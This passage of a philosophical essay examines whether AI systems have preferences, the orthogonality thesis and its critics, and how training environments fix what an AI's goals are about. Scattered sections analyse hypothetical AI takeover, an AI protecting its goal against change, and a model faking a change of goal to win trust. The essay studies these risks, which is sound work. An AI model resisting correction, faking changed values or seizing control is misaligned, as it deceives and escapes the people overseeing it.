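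Advice about donations is close to the original question, so a model could give consistent answers to both without pursuing anything. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations learned from training data. They also suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when a user needs something done. The difference between these explanations matters for safety, because a suppressed preference could reappear when nobody has asked for help.

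### Dividing money and searching for work

Economists usually infer preferences from choices in which something is at stake. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, applied this approach to language models that anyone can download. In one set of experiments, a model divided a sum of money between itself and another party, who could not refuse the split. A purely selfish player would keep everything, but most of the models offered close to half.

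The researchers described these choices with a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. For a player who divides 10 and keeps k, where k is at least half, it is

U = k − β × (2k − 10)

The term in brackets is how much more the player gets than the other party, and β is how much the player minds that difference. With β = 0.3, keeping everything is worth 7 and an even split is worth 5, so the player keeps everything. With β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 4, so the player chooses the even split. The estimates for the models implied a stronger dislike of inequality than people typically show in experiments.

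This apparent fairness changed easily. When Cook and colleagues presented the same decision as a currency exchange, the models became more selfish. Switching from the first to the third person also affected the results, as did directly altering the models' internal activity. In a second set of experiments, the models accepted or rejected a series of job offers, which was meant to test their patience, but their choices were less consistent. Some models also recognised the games from economics texts, so they may have been giving the textbook answer.

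These are revealed preferences, but only in a hypothetical scenario, since the models never received any money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that they may differ from the preferences models express when asked directly. The models in that study gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in dedicated questionnaires than in strategic games. They showed little aversion to inequality in either setting, which is another reason not to treat the Federal Reserve result as a general fact about language models.

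Cook and colleagues write that language models don't want anything because they aren't sentient. This follows if the pleasure theory of desire is true, but not if the action-based theory is. The better reason to doubt that the models want anything is that their preferences change so much with the wording of the prompt.

Some evidence on the other side comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, which reports a direction in the internal activity of two models that tracks which tasks they choose, even when a new prompt changes their preferences. According to MATS, a research training programme in AI alignment, a probe trained on the helpful assistant can also predict and steer the choices of other characters, including an evil one with opposite preferences. So some internal state seems to drive a model's choices between tasks. But if the same state drives the choices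 of both the assistant and its opposite, it represents what the current character favours. There is no sign that the model as a whole endorses one character's preferences over the other's, and in this respect it resembles Frankfurt's wanton.

### Values that share no scale

All these experiments treat a ranking as the basic thing to measure. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is a mistake about people, who form preferences from values and reasons, often when they have to choose. They call a group of common assumptions "preferentist": that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rationality means maximising expected utility, and that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

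Many of these values involve what philosophers call thick concepts. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, explains that a thin concept such as "bad" evaluates something without describing it much, while a thick one such as "cruel" also describes it. If someone avoids a remark because it would be cruel, the word "cruel" gives their reason, whereas a utility of −3 for the remark records only the result of their evaluation.

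The test case is a choice between values that share no common scale. Suppose someone has to write to tell a friend that his novel is poor, and scores each possible letter separately for honesty and kindness.

| Letter | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 5 | 2 |
| Frank, with a kind ending | 5 | 3 |
| Gentle | 3 | 4 |

The second letter is better than the first because it is equally honest and kinder. But neither frank letter is both more honest and kinder than the gentle one. If nothing determines how much kindness makes up for a given loss of honesty, there may be no answer to whether a frank letter or the gentle one is better overall. As with the jobs in Paris and London, the resulting preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function can represent them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend alternatives, such as giving each option several scores and leaving some pairs unranked.

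The writer still has to send something. The first letter beats the gentle one only if they decide that honesty deserves more than half the weight in this case. The preference results from that decision, so it can't explain the decision. It can also be mistaken, for example if the writer has misjudged how much the friend wants the truth. On this account, this is how preferences come to have standards behind them.

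A defender of utility functions can reply that the writer's choices over many letters will reveal how much weight the writer gives to honesty. That is true if the weight stays the same, but it may depend on the friend, the novel and what the writer owes the friend. The reply is also only about predicting choices, and doesn't explain why the writer might look back at a letter and decide it was wrong.

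When a model answers "depends", its values may share no scale, but it may also be indifferent, or training may have taught it to avoid taking sides. Researchers could test for indifference by making one option slightly better, as the kind ending does, and checking whether the model now prefers it. They could test for a habit of avoiding sides by adding details to the case and checking whether the model's choices follow from the considerations it gave.

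Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, such as the norms of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these norms and could use them as standards for judging the machine, just as an owner can judge a thermostat. Premise 2, however, requires the machine to hold the standard itself, and a machine could follow the norms of a good assistant perfectly without doing so.

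### What the argument about risk needs

The argument about risk doesn't require an AI to endorse its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the danger depend on intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness, including preferences about the environment. The paper's example of goal-directedness is a chess program that prefers winning to losing, and such a program doesn't endorse anything. A smoker may walk to the shop in the rain for cigarettes she wishes she didn't want. Likewise, a machine could take over a data centre to pursue a goal it doesn't consider worth having.

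We can therefore replace premise 2 with the weaker claim that whatever behaves intentionally has preferences that motivate it. On the Humean view, this is close to true by definition. Premise 3 then has to mean that these preferences would motivate the system to control its environment, not that they would justify its doing so. With these changes, the argument no longer depends on whether Frankfurt or Korsgaard is right, but we also can't use their richer idea of an agent in it.

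An agent that holds a goal as a standard has a reason to notice its lapses, correct them and return to the goal after a distraction. A mere motive doesn't provide that reason, and it may disappear when someone rewords the prompt, as the models' generosity did. Long-term dangers require goals that last, so an argument that relies on motives alone needs separate evidence that the motives will last. Consistent rankings in forced choices don't provide that evidence, since Zhou and Ackerman found that such rankings may not motivate a model even while it writes a single essay.

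## Whether any level of intelligence can go with any goal

A machine can act on a preference it does not endorse, so it matters a lot which preferences an intelligent machine would have. Many people expect that a machine far cleverer than any human would notice if its goal was cruel or pointless, and would give it up. If they are right, premise 4 is false, because intelligence would guarantee that a machine's goals were decent. The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. People defend several versions of it, and a good argument for one may not support another.

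### Bostrom's two axes

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that nearly every point on it represents a possible agent. A mind of almost any intelligence could have the final goal of making paperclips, calculating the digits of pi, or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to have complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

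Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at planning, for example at scheduling all his painful operations for Tuesdays.

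The thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but Bostrom argues that it doesn't depend on that view. Suppose Hume was wrong, and the belief that cruelty is wrong can motivate by itself. An agent might still have desires strong enough to override that belief, or be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring it. Engineers might also build a system that searches very effectively for ways to reach whatever goal they give it, but has nothing in it that corresponds to a belief or a desire. Anyone who wants to refute the thesis by refuting Hume has to rule out all of these possibilities.

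### A million years to build a paperclip maker

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that the agent could hardly function, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. Armstrong claims that a highly intelligent agent could exist with almost any other goal.

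Armstrong defends the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal mainly by showing what denying it would imply. If no efficient agent could have the final goal of making paperclips, then a rich and highly motivated human society could not design such an agent, even in a million years. Evolution could not produce one under any pressures, and neither could any course of reinforcement learning. The society itself could not pursue the goal efficiently, since a society can also count as an agent. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about people.

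A critic could reply that people would make paperclips only for some further reason, such as money, so paperclips would be their instrumental goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* responds with a case in which aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. To earn the money, they would have to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces many. Neither question is especially hard, and a machine could answer both and then carry out the best plan without being paid. To resist this conclusion, the critic has to explain why being intelligent enough to answer the questions would prevent a machine from using the answers in this way.

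One kind of design clearly has no such obstacle. If an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, engineers can replace its utility function without changing its world-model or planning. But Armstrong admits that neural networks and human beings don't have a separate utility function to swap. For human-level systems of this kind, he relies partly on the variety of human motives. If any person has ever had a goal, however strange, it is reasonable to think that an AI of similar intelligence could have it too.

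### Possible, easy or likely

None of this shows how common intelligent agents with strange goals will be. At least three claims are called the orthogonality thesis.

| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Possible | For almost any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist |
| No harder | Building that agent takes no more than building the intelligence and specifying the goal |
| Equally likely | Knowing how intelligent an agent is gives no information about its goals |

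Arbital calls the "no harder" version the strong form of the thesis. It does not cover impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, suggests stating it in terms of the length of computer code:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

As an invented example, suppose a general planner takes a million lines of code and a description of paperclips takes a hundred. The formula implies that a paperclip maker takes only slightly more than a million lines. If the programmers needed another million to stop the planner from concluding that paperclips are pointless, the "no harder" version would be false, but the "possible" version would still be true.

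Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. He also thinks it would be easier to build a machine that counts sand than one with human values, so he can't believe that all goals are equally likely or equally easy to give a machine.

Many readers still take the thesis in the "equally likely" sense. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a small poll in which 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have at most an extremely weak relationship. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The post criticizes people for defending the claim that hostile AI is possible and then talking as if they had shown it is likely. This is a fair criticism of how people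 use Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments, which are almost entirely about possibility.

### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They state the case as follows:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people could not then control it.
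2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if the first is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal.

| | Orthogonality | Existential risk |
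|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

The top right cell is doubtful because a purely instrumental system may never reason about anything outside its task. A chess program can beat everyone in the world without representing the fact that it runs on electricity. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the wider situation, as an adult does when letting a child win so that both enjoy the game. The bottom left cell is doubtful because people, who have general intelligence, can reflect on their goals and change them, so a mind that surpasses people at everything should be able to do this too.

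Müller and Cannon illustrate the dilemma with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect the program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that it would have the first two insights and not the third.

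Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go program could consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, the claim is false, and a more intelligent program would be less likely to accept it, as with any other false claim. If "negative utility" means a breach of the Ten Commandments, the program could recognise that the claim is true without changing its goal.

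The program could also evaluate whether to change its goal, but it would need a criterion for comparing the old goal with a new one. Since its goal hasn't changed yet, that criterion is still how many games it will win, and keeping the old goal nearly always leads to more wins.

Häggström's reply seems right about the table. To discover its power supply, AlphaGo+++ needs a better model of the world, which is the "strategic awareness" in Carlsmith's argument. A better model adds facts about what causes what. To give up Go for the sake of other people, the program would also have to be disposed to act on what it learned about them, and it is not obvious that a better model would produce this disposition. The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary therefore separates knowing about something from being motivated by it.

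Häggström admits that this reasoning assumes stable final goals are possible, which could be false. It might be false if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even if it is true, people might not be safe. If pleasure is the only good, a perfectly moral machine might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom has discussed this possibility and suggested a compromise in which people could keep the Milky Way.

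### Knowing what is right and not caring

The philosopher Peter Railton gives a more empirical reason for hope. Drawing partly on cognitive deficits in psychopaths, he suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, developers could not easily remove a system's moral sense without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

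In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and that moral reasoning is an ability. A superintelligence might correctly answer every question about what it ought to do, but if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to act on its answers. Zhou and Ackerman's experiments with prizes found a modest gap of this kind between ranking outcomes and working for them.

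This answers the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but it may not be enough to answer Railton. Responding to another person's pain usually involves more than classifying it correctly. If training that produces general intelligence also tends to produce concern for others, then superintelligent paperclip makers are possible but unlikely. Dung grants that this would undermine the argument for risk, even though it is compatible with Bostrom's thesis. Whether training has this effect is an empirical question.

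Other philosophers try to connect knowledge to motivation through moral internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If there are also moral truths that a superintelligence would know, it seems to follow that it would be motivated to do what is right. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, people who believe in moral truths are more likely to reject internalism.

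Dung argues that even if internalism were true, it wouldn't rule out an intelligent machine with harmful goals. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice but feel no inclination to follow it. They say that such a professor is only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which means that a machine without genuine moral judgement could still do this.

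Dung adds some evidence from AI research. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to maximise almost any reward, even a foolish one. For example, video game programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung infers that the reward determines the system's goal, but this is doubtful. One CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting coins, but later ran past a coin to the end of the level. If rewards don't determine goals, developers have less control than Dung supposes, which makes bad goals more of a worry. Dung also leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could train a system to do the complicated and varied tasks a superintelligence could do.

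### Is a foolish goal a failure of intelligence?

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, reject the narrow definition of intelligence. They argue that a machine that finds sophisticated means to a pointless end isn't really intelligent, because it has good reason to do something else. By their definition, a superintelligent paperclip maker is impossible.

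Arbital replies that a definition can't make a machine less powerful. If a machine can build Dyson spheres, structures that would surround a star to capture its energy, then whether philosophers call it intelligent doesn't affect anyone's safety. People who are worried about the machine can restate their argument using "capable" instead.

The definition is therefore only a verbal objection to the orthogonality thesis. It would be a substantive one if machines that ignored good reasons for choosing their goals were also worse at building things. That is a claim about capability, like Railton's, and Wright and Sparks give no evidence for it.

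They propose that engineers build machines that can judge for themselves which ends are good. They think Russell's remedy, making machines uncertain about what people want, doesn't go far enough, because people sometimes want bad things. A machine that judges for itself might prevent some harm, but it can also judge badly, and it may then have less reason to listen when people try to correct it.

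### Whether an agent would protect its goal

In an example from Arbital, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and can predict what he would do after taking it. A paperclip maker would refuse to become a lover of humanity for the same reason. Bostrom calls this tendency to preserve one's goals "goal-content integrity". He allows some exceptions, such as an agent whose final goal is to become compassionate, or one that deletes part of its utility function because that part takes up a lot of memory and will hardly ever matter.

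Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that this picture wrongly separates an agent's goal from its understanding of the world. How an agent understands its goal depends on what it knows. If an agent making paperclips has used up all the paper and all the people, it may wonder whether its products are still paperclips, since there is no paper to clip and nobody to use them. If it decides that they aren't, it will stop much sooner. Scientific progress can also make a goal's meaning unclear. Early chemists believed that things release a substance called phlogiston when they burn, but no such substance exists. Someone who received an old order to collect phlogiston would have to decide whether to give up or to work out what the chemists would have wanted had they known better.

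Totschnig also argues that a mind with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it would ask whether any value supported its own goal, and might drop the goal if none did. If this is right, we have no good reason to fear a superintelligence that only makes paperclips, but we also can't expect one to permanently serve the goal we give it.

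Arbital's description of the paperclip maker suggests a reply. The machine judges each action, including rewriting its own code, only by how many paperclips it would lead to, and never considers whether making paperclips is justified. It could know all about how people justify their goals without applying any of it to its own, just as an atheist can know what a religion requires without following it.

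Which of them is right depends on what sort of preferences the machine has. Totschnig's argument is somewhat convincing for an agent that holds its goal as a standard, in the sense of premise 2, because such an agent has a reason to care whether the standard is a good one. A machine that plans well but endorses nothing has no such reason. The argument about meaning applies to both kinds of machine, because even one that only counts paperclips has to decide what to count. It is a good reason to doubt that an AI will go on interpreting its goal as its designers did, but not a reason to assume that the new interpretation will be better for people.

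Both sides imagine an agent with a definite goal that it either keeps or rejects. Häggström thinks people change their aims partly because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. Current language models have competing sources of goals and may be in a similar position. The argument from Gandhi's pill is a poor guide to such models because they may have no settled goal to protect.

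### Changing a goal in order to be trusted

An agent's goal can also give it a reason to change that goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that needs help from a woman called Alice and promises to reward her. The table shows one possible set of numbers for this example.

| | Alice helps and gets the reward | Alice helps and gets nothing | Alice refuses |
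|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| The AI's score if it also minds breaking promises | 7 | 5 | 2 |

If the AI cares only about paperclips, it will break its promise once Alice has helped, because breaking it yields 10 paperclips and keeping it yields 7. Alice foresees this and refuses to help, so the AI makes only 2. Suppose the AI first rewrites its utility function to subtract 5 whenever it breaks a promise, and lets Alice inspect the change. It will now keep its word, because breaking the promise has a utility of only 5, while keeping it still has a utility of 7. Alice helps, and the AI makes 7 paperclips instead of 2, so it does better by its original goal after it stops caring only about paperclips.

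An AI has to be intelligent enough to see the advantage of changing its goal, so its intelligence affects which goals it ends up with. Miller and colleagues therefore reject what they call strong orthogonality, the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal in every environment. (Arbital's strong form is a different claim, about how hard an agent is to build.) They accept the weaker claim that for almost any such pair, there is some environment where the two are compatible. An AI far more powerful than everyone else doesn't need anyone's trust and can keep its goal. An AI fighting for survival among thousands of equals may have to give up nearly all of its original goal for one that makes other agents treat it well.

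People could benefit from this, but only while an AI still needs their cooperation and people can check what its goals are. Nobody can yet reliably read a language model's goals from its weights, so a model might gain people's trust more easily by faking a change of goal than by actually changing its goal.

### Values that grow with the mind

Human values and human intelligence developed together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always has values built into it. The paper calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario treats intelligence and values as completely separate.

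This is a good reason to expect evolved creatures to have certain kinds of values. Bostrom agrees that an intelligent alien would probably care about things like food, injury and its young. But he points out that an artificial mind has a different origin and need not care about any of them. Training could still tie a system's values to its abilities, as evolution did, but perhaps in a different way.

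Taylor thinks a mind's intelligence affects which goals it is likely to have, but doesn't necessarily lead all intelligent minds to the same goals. Animals with very simple brains tend not to be social, so they are unlikely to have the values of social animals, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't value an elegant proof. As a mind learns more, it also has to translate its values into new concepts. Taylor compares this to the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's, in which the old concepts don't fit exactly into the new theory. Several translations may be possible, and the choice between them may itself be a matter of preference. Taylor calls the relationship between intelligence and goals "oblique" because it lies between a right angle, which represents independence, and a single line, on which all intelligent minds end up with the same goals. Taylor doubts this convergence,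 since something like a paperclip maker seems perfectly coherent.

If Taylor is right, the "no harder" and "equally likely" versions are false, but the "possible" version could still be true. The "no harder" version relies on a formula that adds the length of the intelligence to the length of the goal, which makes sense only if an agent divides neatly into these two parts. The "equally likely" version would fail because some goals become available only to more intelligent minds and others can't be carried over to them.

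One reader of Taylor's post objected that this makes little practical difference. If superintelligent minds could end up with various values, only some of them acceptable to us, then influencing which values they get is as important as ever. Taylor replied that people would have less influence than this suggests, because any values they managed to pass on would change in translation.

### What competition favours

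*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted in April 2026 under the name lumpenspace, accepts that a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips could exist, but argues that training, self-improvement and competition would not plausibly produce one. Such a system would have to keep reinterpreting "paperclip" as its picture of the world changed, and resist every modification that would make it more adaptable at the expense of paperclips. Rivals that valued intelligence and power for their own sake would not have these burdens. The essay therefore concludes that the winners would probably be systems that pursue greater intelligence as an end in itself.

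Even a tiny disadvantage could matter over a long enough competition. If one system grows by 10 per cent in each period, and a second grows by 9.9 per cent because it uses some of its resources for translation, the first will be about 94 times as large after 5,000 periods. But nobody knows how large the disadvantage is, or whether systems that value intelligence for its own sake have other disadvantages. One reader pointed to ants, which are extremely successful without being clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might defeat a few very intelligent ones.

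According to the essay, the strongest objection is that a system with a foolish goal might gain complete control before any rival could outcompete it. The essay replies that staying in control would still be extremely difficult, since the system would have to repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for unknown threats. This shows that the system would need to remain intelligent, but not that it would abandon its paperclip goal, because it could do all of these things to protect its paperclips.

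Several critics on the forum thought the essay was attacking a claim that nobody had made. They said that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could design, and that competition obviously makes some goals more common than others. They added that people who worry about AI have long discussed how a mind's goals change when its concepts change. The critics are right about Bostrom's thesis and about most of Arbital's page. But the poll suggests that a fair number of people do believe something close to the "equally likely" version, and the essay is a reasonable argument against that view. The essay does not argue that AI will be safe, and its author agreed in the discussion that peaceful coexistence with such systems was unlikely.

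### Practices in place of goals

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026), Peli Grietzer makes the more radical objection that rational agents don't have final goals at all. On this view, people act rationally when they take part well in a practice, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice includes its own standards for judging actions, and doing it well tends to create the conditions for doing it well in future.

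Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. An elegant proof is good partly because it belongs to a larger development that it also helps to continue. The mathematician who writes it isn't using it merely as a means to more theorems, but its value doesn't lie only in the proof itself either. Grietzer calls this pattern promoting x "x-ingly". For example, someone who cares about kindness promotes it by being kind, and wouldn't bully people into it.

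A machine with this structure would have no separate final goal to put on Bostrom's second axis. A defender of the thesis could reply that some utility function over whole histories would still describe the machine's behaviour, but Shah pointed out that such a function exists for any behaviour.

Grietzer does not claim that all intelligent agents must be like this, and allows that agents which maximise a goal may also be a natural kind of agent. The essay is therefore consistent with the "possible" version of the thesis. Grietzer mainly challenges the assumption that advanced AI will be a maximiser by default, and suggests that developers should aim for something else.

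It is less clear that practices are safe. A machine devoted to mathematics might take over the planet to get more computing power. Grietzer thinks the practice of mathematics plausibly has natural limits that rule this out, but admits the question is not simple. Some terrible practices also fit the formula. For example, a conqueror who wins wars so as to be able to win more is promoting conquest by conquering. So developers who replaced goals with practices would still have to make sure the machine learned a good one.

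### From possible to likely

Premise 4 as worded requires only that high intelligence doesn't rule out every goal that is bad for people, which is a weaker claim than any version of the thesis. It could be true even if a superintelligence couldn't devote itself to sand or paperclips. Only the Moral Realism Tall Order, or something like it, would rule out all the bad goals, and even then people would be safe only if the true morality happened to favour their survival.

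Some people also argue that an AI's goal will almost certainly be a bad one, because hardly any of the enormous number of possible goals are compatible with human survival. This argument works only if a system's goal is something like a random draw from all possible goals. Training is nothing like that, because developers choose the examples and the rewards, and they start from text that people wrote. Nearly all developers would also prefer not to destroy the world, and *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* suggests that this preference could outweigh even great technical difficulty.

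The middle reading of premise 4, by contrast, is only that some deployed systems will probably have bad goals. Suppose that developers deploy 20 very capable systems, and each has a 5 per cent chance of having goals that are bad for people. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one system has such goals is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If all the developers use the same methods and succeed or fail together, the probability could be as low as 5 per cent, but a failure would then affect all 20 systems. The real numbers depend on how well training works, so they can't be worked out from an argument about which minds are possible.

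## How preferences depend on the environment

How well training works depends partly on the environment, and a model trained in a video game, on a collection of text or in a simulated office may then be used somewhere else. The environment may also help determine what the model's preferences are about. Some philosophers think it even determines whether anything matters to the system at all, because things matter only to a creature that has to keep itself going. Watching a system in only one environment may not be enough to identify its preferences, since several different preferences could produce the same behaviour there. The system might still have a definite preference. For example, a robot might prefer coffee even if nobody could discover this by watching it in a single kitchen.

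### Water on Twin Earth

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth each say they would like some water. Putnam argued that although nothing relevant differs inside their heads, the man on Earth is talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ, because those are the liquids each has dealt with.

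Tyler Burge and others extended the idea from words to thoughts. The resulting view, content externalism, is that what a mental state, including a desire, is about depends partly on its holder's surroundings and history. If someone secretly moved the man to Twin Earth and handed him a glass of XYZ, he would drink it happily, but he wouldn't have got the water he wanted.

Suppose engineers train two identical networks to pick up coins. One receives pictures from a camera in a real room, and the other receives the same pictures from a simulation. The networks end up with the same weights. On an externalist view, the first wants coins and the second wants simulated coins, or whatever in the computer produced the pictures. If the engineers then use the second network to control a robot in the real room, it will pick up real coins as efficiently as the first. Many externalists would add that after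 enough time in the room, the network's internal states would come to be about real coins, though its behaviour would not show the change.

Externalism makes little difference to what a machine will do next. A machine that empties a bank vault does the same damage whether or not it wanted real coins. But externalism matters to anyone who hopes to give a machine a preference for something like human welfare. If the training environment contains only simulated people, the machine may acquire a preference about those simulations, and its designers can't assume that it also covers real people. The problem is less severe for language models, because they learn from text that real people wrote about real coins and real welfare. Their words could refer to the same things, just as the photocopied biography in Lederman and Mahowald's example refers to Shakespeare.

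### What training selected for

Externalism implies that an agent's surroundings help determine what its preferences are about, but not which part of those surroundings a given preference is about. In the standard version of the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that reaches the coin also reaches the end. Ruth Millikan's theory offers a way to decide which of the two the agent's preference is about. It relies on an idea about biological functions. As Barandiaran and Rama summarise it in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, a trait's function is the effect that natural selection favoured it for. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood because that is what helped animals with hearts survive.

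Philosophers often test such theories with the example of a frog, which snaps at any small dark thing that moves past it and will swallow lead pellets if an experimenter throws them. On Millikan's view, the frog's visual state means roughly that there is food, because frogs survived by eating food, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander also appealed to natural selection but thought that the state is about small dark moving things, because that is what the frog's eye detects. On her view, the frog saw the pellet correctly and was unlucky that it wasn't food.

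The same disagreement arises for the CoinRun agent that ran past a coin to the end of the level. The program rewarded the agent for touching the coin, not for reaching the end. If we apply Millikan's approach to training, the agent's internal states had the function of getting it to the coin, so it wanted the coin and went to the wrong place. If we apply Neander's, it wanted something it could detect, such as the wall at the end, and reached it.

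Anyone who reads the game's code can see that the coin caused the reward and the wall didn't. Jerry Fodor's objection, that selection can't distinguish between properties that always occur together, therefore goes too far in this case. But we can't tell from the code whether the agent wanted coins or points. Touching the coin raised the score, and the score changed the weights, so training favoured both.

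Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of him. The copy would talk and act just as he did, but a historical theory like Millikan's oddly implies that it has no beliefs or desires, because it has no history of selection. The theory also implies that a network that got its weights from a random number generator would have no desires, even if it behaved exactly like a trained one. Millikan accepts this result, but many philosophers think it refutes the theory.

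Whichever view is right, the argument about risk depends on preferences that help predict what a system will do. An engineer who believes that the agent "really" wants coins will predict the wrong movement in a level where the coin is in a new place. The training history still helps explain what went wrong, because it shows which things always occurred together.

### Having something at stake

Enactivists think that before asking what a machine's preferences are about, we should ask whether it has preferences of its own. Their argument starts with living cells.

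1. A cell has to keep itself going. It continually makes the parts it consists of, and it must let in food and expel waste, or it will die.
2. Some things therefore help it and others harm it, whatever any observer thinks. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of thing it is.
3. What has value for it depends on what is relevant to it.
4. A machine that doesn't have to keep itself going has nothing at stake, so nothing has value for it. The goals it works towards are other people's.

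Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the second and third steps to restate the problem of alignment. An AI told to solve climate change might get rid of all the people, because nothing in the instruction makes their survival relevant. The usual remedies try to state the goal better or, like Russell's, leave the machine uncertain about it. Cannon instead asks how to make what is relevant to humans relevant to AI, and proposes building AI that is as similar to humans as possible, with a body, surroundings, tools and a precarious life of its own. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic. Cruz argues that any AI with the full range of human intelligence will need a body, and that it will learn to coordinate, be sociable and acknowledge shared resources by living among other bodies. Its values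 would then probably vary no more than human values do.

Even if this is true, human values vary enough to include those of tyrants. Cannon acknowledges that being alike doesn't guarantee agreement, since people are very similar and have still built nuclear weapons. Having the same needs can even cause conflict. For example, two hungry people may fight over the last loaf of bread because they both value it.

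The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen accepts much of the same biology but draws nearly the opposite practical conclusion. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he argues that natural selection made organisms selfish because they had to compete for resources. Developers select AI systems for usefulness, so these systems tend to be submissive. If Heylighen is right, Cannon's proposal would give machines the kind of drive that makes organisms dangerous to one another.

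The fourth step of the argument is about current machines. Heylighen calls a language model "allotelic", meaning that its goals come from others. It has "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. If the power fails in a data centre, the model stops and the staff have to restore the supply. A conversation may contain the words "that makes me feel anxious", but the model's weights stay the same, and deleting the conversation removes every trace of the anxiety.

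### A baby, a toy and a robot that stops

People sometimes value things that are unrelated to their survival or that threaten it, as a hunger striker does. This is a problem for a theory that bases all value on an organism's survival. Barandiaran and Rama address it by proposing that behaviour can also maintain itself. Repeating a habit strengthens it, which makes it more likely to be repeated. One habit alone is more like a parasite than a person, but a web of habits that depend on one another forms an identity, which an action can support or damage. The hunger striker may be preserving a way of life while harming their body. On this account, purposes depend on how a system is organised now, not on its history, so Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person formed by chance, would have purposes from the start.

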